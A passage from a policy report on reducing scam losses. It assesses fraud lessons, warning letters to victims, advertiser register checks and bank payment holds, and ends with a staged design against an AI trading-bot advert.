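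The lessons also helped the least knowledgeable participants least. After six months, the third of participants with the lowest financial literacy showed no measurable benefit from the lesson and reminder. Among the third with the lowest scores on tests of reasoning, vocabulary and number skills, people who had only read the text rated their own chance of losing money in the frauds lower than people who had received no lesson rated theirs. Those who read the text may have remembered the frauds' selling points and forgotten the warnings, but the trial can't show why.

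The trial began in 2019 and measured stated interest rather than payments. A lesson about huge returns should still apply to an AI trading bot, but the AI gives customers a reason to find those returns plausible. A current lesson should probably address this by explaining that no AI can guarantee a profit.

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) published a policy brief on anti-fraud training by interactive phone call for mobile-money users in Uganda. It concludes that reminders help people use skills they already have but don't teach new ones, so they can't replace training. The trained users saved and borrowed more through mobile money, so the training didn't scare them away from it. The brief estimates that if about 8 million people completed the training, it would prevent 160,000–205,000 frauds and save $3.5–4.5 million a year. That is about 50 cents a person per year, so the calls would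 have to be very cheap to pay for themselves.

Tips alone can leave people overconfident. In an online survey by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, participants judged whether each of 12 messages was a scam or genuine. Halfway through, some received advice on spotting scams, which made them more confident on average but no more accurate.

### Letters to people who are already paying

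A warning can also reach people after they have started to pay. In 2013, police and consumer protection officials in Western Australia began looking for residents who were sending money to five West African countries where many romance scammers operate. According to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*, they analyse transfer data, remove business payments and people supporting relatives, and write to the remaining households to warn of a likely fraud. Anyone who keeps paying gets a more detailed letter. About 60% of people stopped after the first letter, and about 40% of those who got the second letter stopped then.

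WA ScamNet found that 72% of recipients in the 2014–15 evaluation stopped sending money to West Africa, up from 64% a year earlier. Reported losses to romance fraud in the state also fell 55% in a year, from A$10.9 million to A$4.9 million, according to its *Project Sunbird*.

The officials had no comparison group of suspected victims who received no letter, so the 72% doesn't measure the letters' effect. Some people would have stopped anyway because they ran out of money or saw through the scam. If 40% would have stopped without a letter, for example, the letters would account for 32 of the 72 percentage points.

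Some victims may also have found another way to pay. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre notes that the evaluation covered only three months and the five countries. Scammers were increasingly asking for transfers to Australian bank accounts, where intermediaries passed the money on, which appealed to victims who knew the risks of sending money abroad. The evaluation would count a victim who switched to an Australian account after a letter as a success. Australia's consumer regulator sent almost 1,500 similar letters in late 2014, and about 60% of recipients stopped sending money for at least six weeks. However, the regulator's deputy chair said it was too early for firm conclusions, according to Scamwatch.

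Better evidence comes from the United States, where researchers randomly assigned the addresses of older people who had paid mail scammers to receive one of two mailings or none. One was a single letter from the Postal Inspection Service telling recipients that they had paid a scammer and might be targeted again. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (2024) reports that fewer recipients became victims again. Random assignment answers the main objection to the Australian figures. However, mail scams may be easier to give up than an online romance or a trading account that appears to be growing.

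Letters have two advantages over lessons. They go to people who are probably losing money at the time, and they are about a payment the reader remembers making. Officials would need different data to use letters against trading-bot scams, because customers often pay in cryptocurrency. Public blockchains record those transfers, so a crypto exchange could identify customers who had sent money to an address that a regulator had linked to a scam.

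### Registers, advert checks and payment delays

Lessons, labels and letters leave the decision to the victim, but someone else can also block the advert or the payment. This matters because few participants in the experiments suspected that an AI was working against them. The OSC recommends first protections that cover all investors, then ones that help individuals protect themselves.

A register of authorised firms works only if somebody consults it, and most of the young adults in the FCA's survey would not. Checking can also mislead people, as it did when BG Wealth sent investors to look up its genuine but meaningless filings. A platform or bank can protect people more reliably by checking specifically whether a firm has permission to offer the investment to the public.

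A social media platform could ask that question before running an investment advert, without having to judge whether the AI exists or works. It would also have to use the contact details on the register to confirm that the advertiser is the firm it names, because operators such as those behind Cryptoaiml impersonate real companies.

Australia passed a law in February 2025 that gives banks, telecoms companies and social media platforms strict duties to prevent scams. The duties were still not in force in April 2026, according to *Australians lost $2 billion to scams* (2026). Australia's scam losses rose by 7.8% in 2025 to more than A$2 billion, including more than A$837 million from investment scams. These losses predate the duties taking effect, so they can only serve as a baseline for judging them later.

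Banks can also delay suspicious payments, which would weaken the scammer's demand to act today. In these scams the customer makes the payment willingly, which the British industry calls authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* describes how criminals exploit victims' behavioural biases to obtain such payments.

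A delay alone won't persuade a customer who trusts the scammer, though. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) cites cases in which bank staff tried and failed to talk customers out of sending money to probable fraudsters. A delay is more useful if the bank investigates the recipient in the meantime and can refuse the payment. Banks also have to choose which payments to delay. If one in 1,000 first payments to a new recipient went to a scammer, a bank that delayed them all would hold up 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

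### A worked design for one advert

Suppose a British social media user sees this advert: "Our AI wins 98% of its trades. Start with £250. Places close tonight." It leads to a chat group, then to an app, and finally to a request to buy cryptocurrency by bank transfer. The table lists a check for each stage.

| Stage | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | A regulator offers a short lesson, and later a reminder | Randomised trial: 10% less interest in frauds three months after the reminder (Burke and colleagues) |
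| Before the advert runs | The platform confirms that the seller, or an authorised firm that approved the advert, is on the FCA's register, and that the advertiser is who it claims to be | Indirect: British law already bans unauthorised promotions, and the SEC's cases involve false identities and misleading filings |
| When the advert appears | The platform or browser warns that the seller has no authorisation | Randomised trial with pretend money: 31% less put into scams (OSC) |
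| In the chat group | An AI helper on the user's phone flags suspicious conversations | Experiments in which such a helper improved detection (Tan and colleagues) |
| At the first payment | The bank holds the money, checks the seller and tells the customer what it found | Indirect: people resisted a bad adviser much better after seeing the right answers (Jones and colleagues) |
| After a payment | The bank or the police write to the customer | 72% stopped paying, with no comparison group (WA ScamNet), and a randomised trial of letters to mail-fraud victims |

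The warning on the advert is for sellers who get past the platform's check, for example by presenting the bot as a free course. It should say something like "This seller has no permission to offer investments in Britain. No AI can guarantee a profit", rather than announce that the advert or the product uses AI. The first sentence gives a fact about this seller, which should be harder to dismiss than a general scam warning, and the second addresses why the customer believes the promise.

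The chat group is the weakest point in the design, because the platform may not be able to read the messages and the scammer has weeks to win the customer's trust. Tan and colleagues' helper predicts what a scammer would probably say next, so the user can compare the prediction with the actual message. But they found that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to help from an AI. Switching the helper on by default would be sensible, because people could then benefit from it without first suspecting a scam.

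When the customer tries to pay, the bank should tell them what it found instead of asking "Are you sure?" A customer who has seen a month of invented profits will probably say yes, and needs facts about the seller, just as Jones's students needed the right answers. A bank could measure the benefit of the hold by first applying it to a random half of qualifying payments and comparing the two groups' losses.

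The letter has to arrive before the scammer demands a "tax" on withdrawals. It should describe that demand and explain that a real broker could deduct a fee from the balance, so that the victim can easily test the next message from the app.

The platform's check matters most, because it can prevent losses without changing anybody's mind. Suppose the 10% reduction from the lesson and reminder and the 31% reduction from the warning both carried over to real money, and neither weakened the other. People would still send about £620,000 of every £1 million they would otherwise have sent to such scams (0.90 × 0.69 = 0.62). An advert check could achieve the same reduction by keeping out 38% of the scams, provided the sellers didn't advertise elsewhere. To prevent that, the check would have to apply to all the large platforms at once.
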